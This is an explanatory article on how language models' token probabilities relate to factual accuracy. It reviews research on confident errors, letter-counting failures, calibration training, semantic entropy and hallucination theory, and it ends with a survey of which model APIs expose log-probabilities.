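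Suppose a model answers questions by following a rule that is right 99% of the time. If it gives the rule's answer a 99% probability and the other answer 1%, its score, the difference between the two, is 0.98, and its confidence is well calibrated. But the exceptions to the rule get the same score as every other case. If someone asks mostly about exceptions, most of the answers will be wrong and the scores will still be high.

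### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for such errors in base models and assistants from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families.

They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they put harmless text before each question. In one version, someone who sounds like a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are studying for a hard test, Alice is the smarter one, and Bob only needs to pass. The second version also contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

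These additions made the models get some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured how certain the models were in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and semantic entropy, which is based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

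Confident errors were less common than that range suggests. After the child's request, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right answers to trivia questions. About 20% of the wrong answers, or roughly 140, had a first-token probability above the 0.5 cutoff, so the cutoff would miss them. They made up only 0.7% of all answers, so someone relying on the cutoff would seldom meet one.

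Post-training raised the scores of the errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a score of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's had a score of at least 0.9. Gemma 2's certainty in its errors was about the same with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

The same confident errors often appeared after both prompts. When the Mistral assistant answered trivia questions, 36% of the confident errors that appeared after either prompt appeared after both. The overlap between random sets of errors of the same size was 8%, so the confident errors aren't just noise.

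However, the least certain errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. Their overlap was 14% for the Mistral assistant and 23% for the base model, compared with 28% for the base model's confident errors. Consistency across prompts is therefore not unique to confident errors, at least in the base model.

Simhi and colleagues give some examples of confident errors after the child's request, including these three from assistants:

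| Question | Original answer | Answer after the child's request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the third Harry Potter book? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Who played the mom on *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |

The first error seems to come from association after all, since Rowling's name must appear with the book far more often than the publisher's does. The model had the right answer available, but the extra text seems to have shifted its output towards the more common name.

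The third answer isn't really wrong, because June Lockhart played the mother in the original 1960s series and Molly Parker played her in the 2018 remake. The researchers removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors with filters for synonyms and near matches, but these filters won't catch a second correct answer. Some of the confident errors may therefore be problems with the answer key.

### Knowledge and certainty

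A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty. If the model can't produce the right answer, a confident error may come from memorised misinformation or a plausible invention, but if it can, the error needs a different explanation.

The follow-up used more natural prompts, such as a request for clear and accurate answers based on verifiable facts. Confident errors still made up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

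Answering correctly six times is indirect evidence that a model knows something. The researchers tested whether this evidence was reliable by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. The shift adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts the models seemed to know and 5% to 7% on facts they didn't seem to know. The difference supports the classification, although most of the errors on known facts remained.

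Different models also made different errors. On questions that both models in a pair could answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Models from different companies were presumably trained on many of the same web pages. If associations in that text caused most of these errors, the overlap would probably be larger.

Detectors based on certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, while linear probes did almost equally well on both. In the surname experiment, however, probes failed too. A plausible explanation is that a probe can pick up traces of a correct answer that the model has stored but not used, and the model has no correct answer stored for a stranger with an invented name.

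### Common falsehoods and outdated facts

Sometimes the model gives a wrong answer because its training text states the same false claim, as with a myth that most writers repeat. In the Adve error, by contrast, the words were strongly linked, but the text may never have stated the false claim.

A model can give a high score to an answer that was correct when its training text was written but is now outdated. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model trained on text that ends in 2021 may give "Nur-Sultan" a high score even if every source behind that score was reliable.

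Adding newer text doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the old text remains in the training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that 950 passages use the old name and 50 use the new one. If nothing in the prompt indicates the date, an ideal base model gives the old name a score of 0.95.

Two changes to the prompt can help distinguish outdated facts from myths. Adding the year 2021 to a question about Kazakhstan's capital makes "Nur-Sultan" correct, whereas a myth is false whatever the date. Making the prompt look like the start of an encyclopedia entry should lower the score of a myth that encyclopedias don't repeat, but it may not lower the score of an outdated fact, since old encyclopedia entries state it.

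A model could in principle be less certain about facts that tend to change, such as who holds an office, than about the length of a river. But if the training text always names the same prime minister, giving that name a lower probability to allow for a future election would only increase the pretraining loss.

### Two r's in "strawberry"

The best-known confident error may be the claim that "strawberry" has two r's. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reported that most models gave this answer. Both it and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) give the usual explanation, which is that the model receives tokens instead of letters, so its input doesn't show how the word is spelled. GPT-4o, for instance, receives "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry".

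*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 random words and found that both open and commercial models struggled to count the occurrences of a given letter in a word, the word's total characters, and its distinct characters.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models on 10,000 words to find out which features of a word cause trouble. They asked for the count of every letter in each word. (Their prompt used "strawberry" as the worked example, with three r's.) GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models made one in more than half. The correlations with errors were as follows:

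| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors, range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Word frequency made almost no difference. Repeated letters mattered most, and the models usually undercounted letters that appeared two or three times. The table exaggerates the effect of word length, because one wrong count made the whole word wrong and longer words offer more chances to miscount.

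Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at letters that appear exactly twice in a word. The error rate was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in two different ones. The models were also good at counting letters that appear once, and they seldom listed letters that weren't in the word. The models evidently encode a good deal about how their tokens are spelled, so the main difficulty seems to be counting.

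In *See the Text* (2025), replacing text tokens with images of the words raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters only from 58% to 64%. The small gain suggests that tokens hiding the spelling of words is only part of the problem, although the model may also have had trouble reading letters from the images.

Random strings are less familiar than real words, but their tokens also hide less of the spelling, so comparing them does not cleanly separate the effects of spelling and familiarity. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tests, tokens average 3.2 characters in English text and 1.9 in random strings.

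Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had models with 2 to 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier recovered the correct count from the models' internal activity at the end of the word more than 80% of the time.

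The error therefore arises between reading the word and writing the answer. Part of the information is lost before it reaches the final position in the prompt. The last layers then move probability away from the correct count and towards a default. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the default is always "1", and the final layer raises its probability by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2, which spreads its answers almost evenly over the three counts, the shift is about 7 points.

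These are the most relevant probabilities for the strawberry example, but they don't show how confident any model was that the word has two r's, because Datta and colleagues measured average shifts over many words and Fu and colleagues recorded only the answers. When people say that chatbots got the question "confidently" wrong, they are usually describing the tone of the answers.

#### Is it a case of co-occurrence?

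The mistaken answer that "strawberry" has two r's probably doesn't come from spelling advice alone. People giving such advice write "two r's" to mean the double r in "berry", which might have contributed to this one answer. But that can't explain similar errors across thousands of random words, or why the error rate depends on repeated letters and not on how common the word is.

Frequency may matter in a different way. Most letters appear in a word once or not at all, so a low number is the best guess for a model that can't use its information about a word. Fu and colleagues suggest such guessing as one possible cause, and Qwen's constant answer of "1" is consistent with it. But the guess would come from how often each number is the answer to counting questions in general, not from a link between "strawberry" and "two".

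The question is now so famous that models may answer it from co-occurrence in their training data. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly when asked directly, but small variations still led to wrong answers. Gemini got it wrong when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. There were also signs that developers had trained recent models on the question.

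If so, a high score for "three" may reflect a memorised answer, and the same memory would produce a confident error on the misspelled word. These examples come from a few deliberate attempts to trip up models that have since been replaced, so they don't give an error rate for today's models. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out the letters before it counts them, as GPT-4o did in 2024.

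### Can training remove confident errors?

One approach is to teach a model to say "I don't know". Wang and colleagues added examples of this answer to their small models' training data, using questions about people who appeared nowhere else in it. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown people with similar names.

As the tie between surnames and attributes became stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. The drop in correct answers is surprising because a guess from the surname would often have been right. The models were probably refusing some questions they could have answered. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

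Refusal training was also narrow. When the researchers taught a model to refuse questions about one attribute of unknown people, such as their university, it didn't learn to refuse questions about their other attributes, even when surnames carried no information.

Another approach is to train a model to predict whether it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option.

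After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on new topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the gain may come from a change in method, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

To check what the trained models had learned to predict, the researchers compared the confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. Output consistency uses the same formula as Gabriel and Wang's first-token score, 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, but applies it to the answer options.

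Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but the accuracy is 0.97 if the most probable option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, confidence was more closely correlated with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was often high even when the model reliably chose a wrong answer. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

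The difference seems to depend on how similar a question is to the training questions. The arithmetic test was very similar to the arithmetic training, while the medical test covered different specialties from the medical training. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns which familiar topics it does badly on, and on unfamiliar topics relies on how strongly it favours an answer.

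On unfamiliar topics, then, this training mostly recovered information already in the token probabilities. That is little help with confident errors, where those probabilities are misleading. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors internally, because a false belief and a true one can produce the same signal. The models they tested answered without reasoning and were small by current standards, so this may be less true of larger models that can check their work.

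There is some evidence that calibration training carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems and reports better-calibrated confidence on trivia and graduate-level science questions. The results on SimpleQA were mixed, and the models got only about 5% of those questions right, leaving few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Better average calibration is also compatible with Yax and colleagues' results, since confidence that tracks how consistently a model gives an answer can improve calibration without exposing the errors the model makes most consistently.

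The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model can't compute its own accuracy without an outside source of correct answers. Training can therefore lower a model's confidence in a particular myth, or about a topic it handles badly, if someone has checked the answers. Lowering its confidence in an error that nobody has found yet is much harder.

### Finding the cause of a particular error

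A few checks can narrow down the cause of a confident error. The date and the answer key are sensible places to start, because they may show that the answer wasn't wrong.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Look up when, and in what sense, the answer could be true | It was true at an earlier date | Outdated fact |
| | It is true of another version, such as a remake | Incomplete answer key |
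| Ask the bare question several times, in different wordings | The right answer usually comes back | The model knows the fact, but the original prompt led it astray |
| Search for the false claim itself | Many sources state it | Common falsehood |
| Replace the specific name with an invented one | The answer and its score barely change | Association with the rest of the question |
| Break the task into steps, such as spelling a word before counting its letters | The error disappears | Failed calculation |

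For the Adve question, one would replace her name with an invented computer scientist's. If the model still gave the Association for Computing Machinery as its answer with about the same score, the answer would depend on the profession, not on anything the model had learned about her. If the score fell sharply, her name must have contributed to the original answer, and it would be worth searching for a source that makes the false claim.

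An error can have more than one cause. The assistant that named J.K. Rowling as a publisher could give the right answer, and it would probably also name her as the publisher of an invented Harry Potter book. In that case, her association with Harry Potter explains why the assistant produced her name, and the child's request explains why it did so that time instead of giving the right answer.

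## Right answers with low scores

A right answer can get a low score because it can be worded in other ways, because the question has other right answers, or because the model has only weakly learned the fact. Only the last is a good reason to doubt the answer, but the score alone doesn't show which cause applies.

### One answer, several wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it gives these answer probabilities (the numbers are invented):

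| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 |
| It's Paris | 0.30 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.15 |
| All wrong answers together | 0.05 |

The three right wordings add up to 0.95, so the model will almost certainly name the right city. But no single wording scores above 0.50, and "The capital is Paris" scores 0.15. Someone who rejects every answer below 0.40 will throw out a correct answer in 45% of runs.

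Most of the drop in probability happens at the start of the answer. If "It's" is a single token with a probability of 0.31 and "Paris" follows it with a probability of 0.97, the whole answer has a probability of 0.30. The model is nearly certain of the city once it has written "It's", so the score is low mainly because the model could have begun the answer differently.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave this problem its name in *Surface Form Competition*. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 answer multiple-choice questions by scoring the text of each option. GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it scored "Canada" higher.

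A wrong answer can be the most likely text even when the right answer has a higher total probability, because that total can be split across several wordings. For example, if the right answer has three wordings with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, its total is 0.60, but a wrong answer with a single wording at 0.40 still ranks first.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

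$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". Suppose this phrase has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "cup" has 0.004 and 0.002. "Cup" has the higher raw probability after the question, but the corrected scores are 100 for "whirlpool bath" and 2 for "cup". This is pointwise mutual information again, without the logarithm and calculated from a model's probabilities instead of document counts.

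With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on common-sense questions. On an easier set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers in that set are stock phrases, so favouring likely phrases had helped before the correction.

The researchers also flipped one test so that different wordings of an option no longer compete. In the original version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, the options come first and the model scores the same ending, "so the bar closed", after each. In the original version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less likely, though it is an equally good explanation. In the flipped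 version, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 after either wording.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings was the main factor limiting the accuracy of raw probabilities on this test. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over eight models, flipping the sentences raised the accuracy of raw probabilities by less than one percentage point, while the correction raised it by almost three. But the flipped sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy.

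### Several right answers

Llama 2 gave "Barack" a probability of only 0.377 when asked to name a US president, although it was the most likely first token. The model gave a very high probability to its answer about the future of the universe, an unsolved question in physics. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had learned the names of many presidents but only one hypothesis about the universe. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore reject a correct answer about presidents while accepting an unproven one about the universe.

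A probability also doesn't show how much evidence the model has. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a question appears three times in one model's training data, once each with the answers a, b and c. In another model's training data, it appears 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. Both models should give each answer a probability of one third, although the second has far more evidence that these are the possible answers.

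Their remedy is to use the logits, which exist before softmax turns them into shares. The method takes the $K$ largest logits, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_K$, and measures how little evidence the model has with

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

where EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. If the two largest logits are both 20, EU is 2/42, or 0.05. If they are both 2, it is 2/6, or 0.33. In both cases the two tokens are equally likely, so their probabilities don't show the difference.

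In one example, a conversation about diabetes, Llama 2 had high epistemic uncertainty (EU) when it recommended chromium, which suggests that the recommendation was a guess. It had low EU and several strong candidates when it wrote a comma that many other words could have replaced.

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so pretraining doesn't directly push the logits' overall level to reflect how much evidence the model has seen. The level may still reflect this as a by-product, but that has to be tested for each model.

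### Facts seen once

A low score can also mean that the model has barely learned the fact. The best-known theory of such cases is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from a pattern.

The central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. If the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 are about people whose birthday it mentions only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate as its estimate of the chance that the next question from the same source will be about someone whose birthday the text never mentions.

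For those people, a model that names a date can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate over all the questions should therefore be about 20%. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then its output would no longer match the training text, and pretraining rewards that match.

The unavoidable errors in this example are about birthdays that the text never mentions. The birthdays stated once are used only to estimate how many are missing. A model that memorised every birthday in the text, including those stated once, would still have an error rate of about 20%. People often misread the result to mean that models get facts wrong if they have seen them only once.

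The exact theorem is weaker than the round number suggests. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guarantee is about 18%.

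Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without questions or the option of not answering. Their analysis gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, so those errors need another explanation. *Innovation* (2026) adds new lower bounds and restates the earlier result as a rule that a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training text, with each fact weighted by how often it comes up.

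#### Is the low score a fault?

If a calibrated model has to name a birthday that the text never mentions, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365, or 0.003. This score is still correct when the guess happens to be right, because such guesses are right about once in 365 times.

A model can partly learn a fact, such as a date, that it saw only once in training. Suppose it gives the right date a probability of 0.30. If 30% of answers with similar scores are right, the score accurately reflects weak evidence. If 90% are right, the model is underconfident and the score is too low.

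I would expect most low scores on rare facts to be accurate in base models, since pretraining penalises miscalibration.

A model may give a correct birthday a low probability because it has little trace of the fact. The date may still be beyond doubt to anyone who has the obituary that states it.

Calibration on rare facts also has a drawback. Miao and Kearns (2025) point out in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* that perfect calibration could force a model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, including false ones. The same uncertainty that lowers the score of a rare true statement also makes it possible for the model to invent a date.

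No one seems to have published measurements of the scores models give to correct answers about facts seen once. The theory predicts error rates, and most studies of frequency record only whether the model was right. The nearest evidence is indirect. Merullo and colleagues used the log-probabilities of right answers to estimate how common facts were, and the estimates were rough.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a rare fact, Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If the model had given any one date a probability of 0.9, it would have produced three different answers less than 3% of the time, so its probability was probably spread widely across dates.

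According to "Why Language Models Hallucinate", models still guess when unsure after post-training because of the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. The paper suggests stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

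### The same probabilities, different competitors

A model that gives its two leading candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 may be choosing between "big" and "huge" or between "big" and "small". The probabilities are the same either way, so no formula that uses only probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces GURI, a detector that uses the tokens themselves as well as their probabilities. At each position in an answer, GURI takes the ten most likely tokens and their probabilities. It identifies each token by a fixed list of random numbers, which it combines with the token's probability. A small neural network then estimates from the whole sequence whether the answer is right. The researchers trained the network on answers they had already graded.

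They compared it with LOS-Net, an earlier trained detector that uses only probabilities, and with simple scores such as the average or lowest token probability. These are the AUROCs on three question sets, averaged over three open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters:

| Questions | Best simple score | Probabilities only (LOS-Net) | Probabilities and tokens (GURI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.4% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
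| Natural Questions, with a passage | 55.9% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| TriviaQA | 62.3% | 76.4% | 79.9% |
| Average | 60.2% | 72.1% | 79.1% |

Adding the tokens raised the average by 7 percentage points. On GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI provides only ten log-probabilities per position, the average rose from 67.4% to 71.8%, although the TriviaQA result fell slightly. The competing tokens mattered most. A version of GURI that received the names of only the competitors did at least as well as the full version, while one that received only the chosen token's name did worse.

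Whether GURI distinguishes competing wordings of the same fact from competing facts is less clear. Random name tags contain no information about meaning, so they can't indicate that "huge" is closer to "big" than "small" is. Yet they worked better than tags from a trained language model, which do contain that information. GURI may instead have learned that certain competitors tend to accompany wrong answers.

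Some of the gain could also come from the grading. The researchers counted an output as right if the accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so "no" would match the first two letters of "not". They also let the open models keep writing to 100 tokens after the answer had ended. A detector given the tokens could learn where such accidental matches are likely. When the researchers moved detectors between Natural Questions and the other two sets, the average AUROC was about 53% with or without the tokens, though Natural Questions was also the only set that came with passages.

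### Adding up the wordings

A more direct way to deal with competing wordings is to group answers by meaning. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in *Nature* in 2024. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

With the wrong answers counted as one group, the entropy in the Paris example is 1.14 nats across wordings but only 0.20 nats across meanings. If the same four probabilities belonged to four different cities, grouping by meaning would leave the entropy at 1.14 nats.

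*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, explains why such groups can have calibrated probabilities even though models are pretrained only to predict tokens. They start with a collapsing function, which assigns every possible answer to a group. For trivia questions, they used a second language model to reduce each answer to a short form, such as "Paris", and then judge which short forms meant the same thing. For most of the maths problems, they used simple text rules to extract the final number or expression.

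If $B$ is the collapsing function, the probability of a group $k$ is the total probability of all the answers $z$ in it:

$$P(k \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid \text{question})$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group, which is 0.95 in the Paris example. The researchers estimated it from sampled answers. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

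#### Why predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.6/0.7, and the probability of everything else by 0.4/0.3, would lower the average loss by about 0.023 per question without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

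They then assume that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up naming Paris, because it writes one token at a time and has to start adjusting the probabilities at the first token. It needs to predict only how often it would name Paris, not whether Paris is right. The researchers prove weaker versions of these steps and present the full argument as a conjecture.

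The argument led to three predictions:

1. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer immediately.
2. Post-training that doesn't minimise cross-entropy can break this calibration.
3. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model often can't tell what it will answer until it has done the working.

The researchers tested these on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, written reasoning, and ran more than 650 evaluations.

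Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. The assistants were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

Reasoning made base models underconfident on maths problems. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, even when many runs ended in something else. If 28 of 50 runs end in the right number and the other 22 are scattered over different wrong ones, the semantic confidence is only 0.56, but answers with such scores were right far more often than that. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on competition-level ones.

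To test the proposed explanation more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, mainly when the model reasoned before answering. Checking the add-on's predictions needs no answer key, since they are compared only with the model's own answers.

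The questions in SimpleQA were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Base models were still calibrated on them, so low semantic confidence was mostly an accurate sign of weak knowledge. This is only indirect evidence about rare facts, because hard questions aren't always about rare facts and the study didn't count how often the facts appeared in training.

#### What grouping costs and what it misses

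Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question. For 10,000 questions, that is 500,000 answers to generate and group for each model and style. Fewer samples take less compute but give a rougher estimate. If the true semantic confidence is 70%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 answers and about 14 with 10.

Grouping also solves only the problem of competing wordings:

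| Reason for the low answer probability | Semantic confidence | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | High | "Paris", "It's Paris" |
| Several right answers | Low | Barack Obama, Abraham Lincoln |
| Weakly known fact | Low | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January |

A model that names a different president each time it is asked for one has low semantic confidence, even if it is never wrong. To tell this apart from ignorance, someone has to check whether the answers can all be true. High semantic confidence doesn't prove that an answer is right either, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their calibration result to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions.

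### When the question changes its wording

If a score measured only the model's confidence in a fact, rewording the question wouldn't change it. Xia and colleagues tested something close to this with 11 models. They kept the question the same but used ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared the scores only where the model gave answers with the same meaning.

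Across the ten instructions, a score based on the answer's token probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.06 on science questions and 0.05 on questions about people, places and works. If a typical answer averages 0.70, it would score between about 0.64 and 0.76 under most instructions. This variation is enough to move some answers across a cutoff, but far smaller than the gap Kim and Kang found between prompts. It is probably small because all ten instructions asked for only the answer, which left little room for different wordings.

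The researchers also kept the instruction fixed and sampled ten answers to each question. Among answers with the same meaning, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.08 on the science questions and 0.06 on the others. Scores generally differed more between answers with different meanings, so the score of a short answer depends on its content as well as its wording.

Rewording the fact itself produces larger changes. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) paraphrased several thousand statements about eight times each and measured how confident eight models were that each version was true. For many facts the confidence hardly changed, but for some its standard deviation across paraphrases was 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means roughly half the paraphrases scored near 0 and the other half near 1.

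These measurements came from a trained probe that reads a model's internal activity, not from token probabilities. Competition between possible answers can't explain the variation, because the probe doesn't score an answer's wording. The models may have recognised some facts in one wording and not in another. But the researchers trained the probe only on the original statements, so the probe may account for part of the variation.

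Overall, the paraphrases made little difference to how well the scores separated true statements from false ones. A method can therefore look stable across a dataset while its score for a particular fact depends heavily on the wording. Mahaut and colleagues also note that the probability of a token sequence measures a model's confidence in how it words a claim, rather than in the claim itself. Wording should affect the score least when a question has only one possible answer and that answer is a single word, and most when the model could have written its sentence in dozens of ways.

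## What a reader can learn from scores on a model's output

Token probabilities mainly help a reader looking for hallucinations decide what to check first. They rank short answers fairly well and long text much less well, and several of the newest models don't provide them.

### Which models provide scores

Chat apps generally show only the text. To see the scores, a reader needs either a company's developer interface or a model running on their own computer.

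According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they don't provide log-probabilities.

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why these models no longer returned log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this is intended for all the Gemini 3 models, but it didn't say whether later models would return them. Anthropic's interface for Claude didn't offer log-probabilities in 2025 either.

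| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Open-weight models on one's own computer | Yes, for every token in the vocabulary |

The alternatives to a chosen token are often the most informative part of a low score, but a company may provide the chosen token's score without them. In spring 2026, developers reported in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of each token they wrote when reasoning was switched off. When one developer asked for two or more candidates per position, GPT-5.1 returned them, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 candidates, while its smaller version still failed.

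Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have these restrictions. Gabriel and Wang ran three of them with the free transformers library on one graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

If a reader switches reasoning off to get the scores, the model writes a different answer, possibly a worse one. The scores apply to that answer and don't measure what the model's confidence would have been with reasoning on.

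If a model's scores are hidden, a reader can instead feed its text into an open model and record the probability that the open model gives each token. These probabilities measure how well the text fits the open model's predictions, so a correct fact that only the original model learned may get a low score.

### What one response can show

The methods that take the least compute use a single response and no extra training. Of two examples from 2026, one suits short answers and the other is meant to find the least reliable part of a longer text.

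#### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang's first-token score measures how concentrated the probabilities are where the answer begins. They tested it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. They compared it with the percentage the model stated when asked, and with agreement, the share of ten additional sampled answers that had the same meaning as the original one. These are the AUROCs:

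| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 70.1% | 77.5% | 84.2% |
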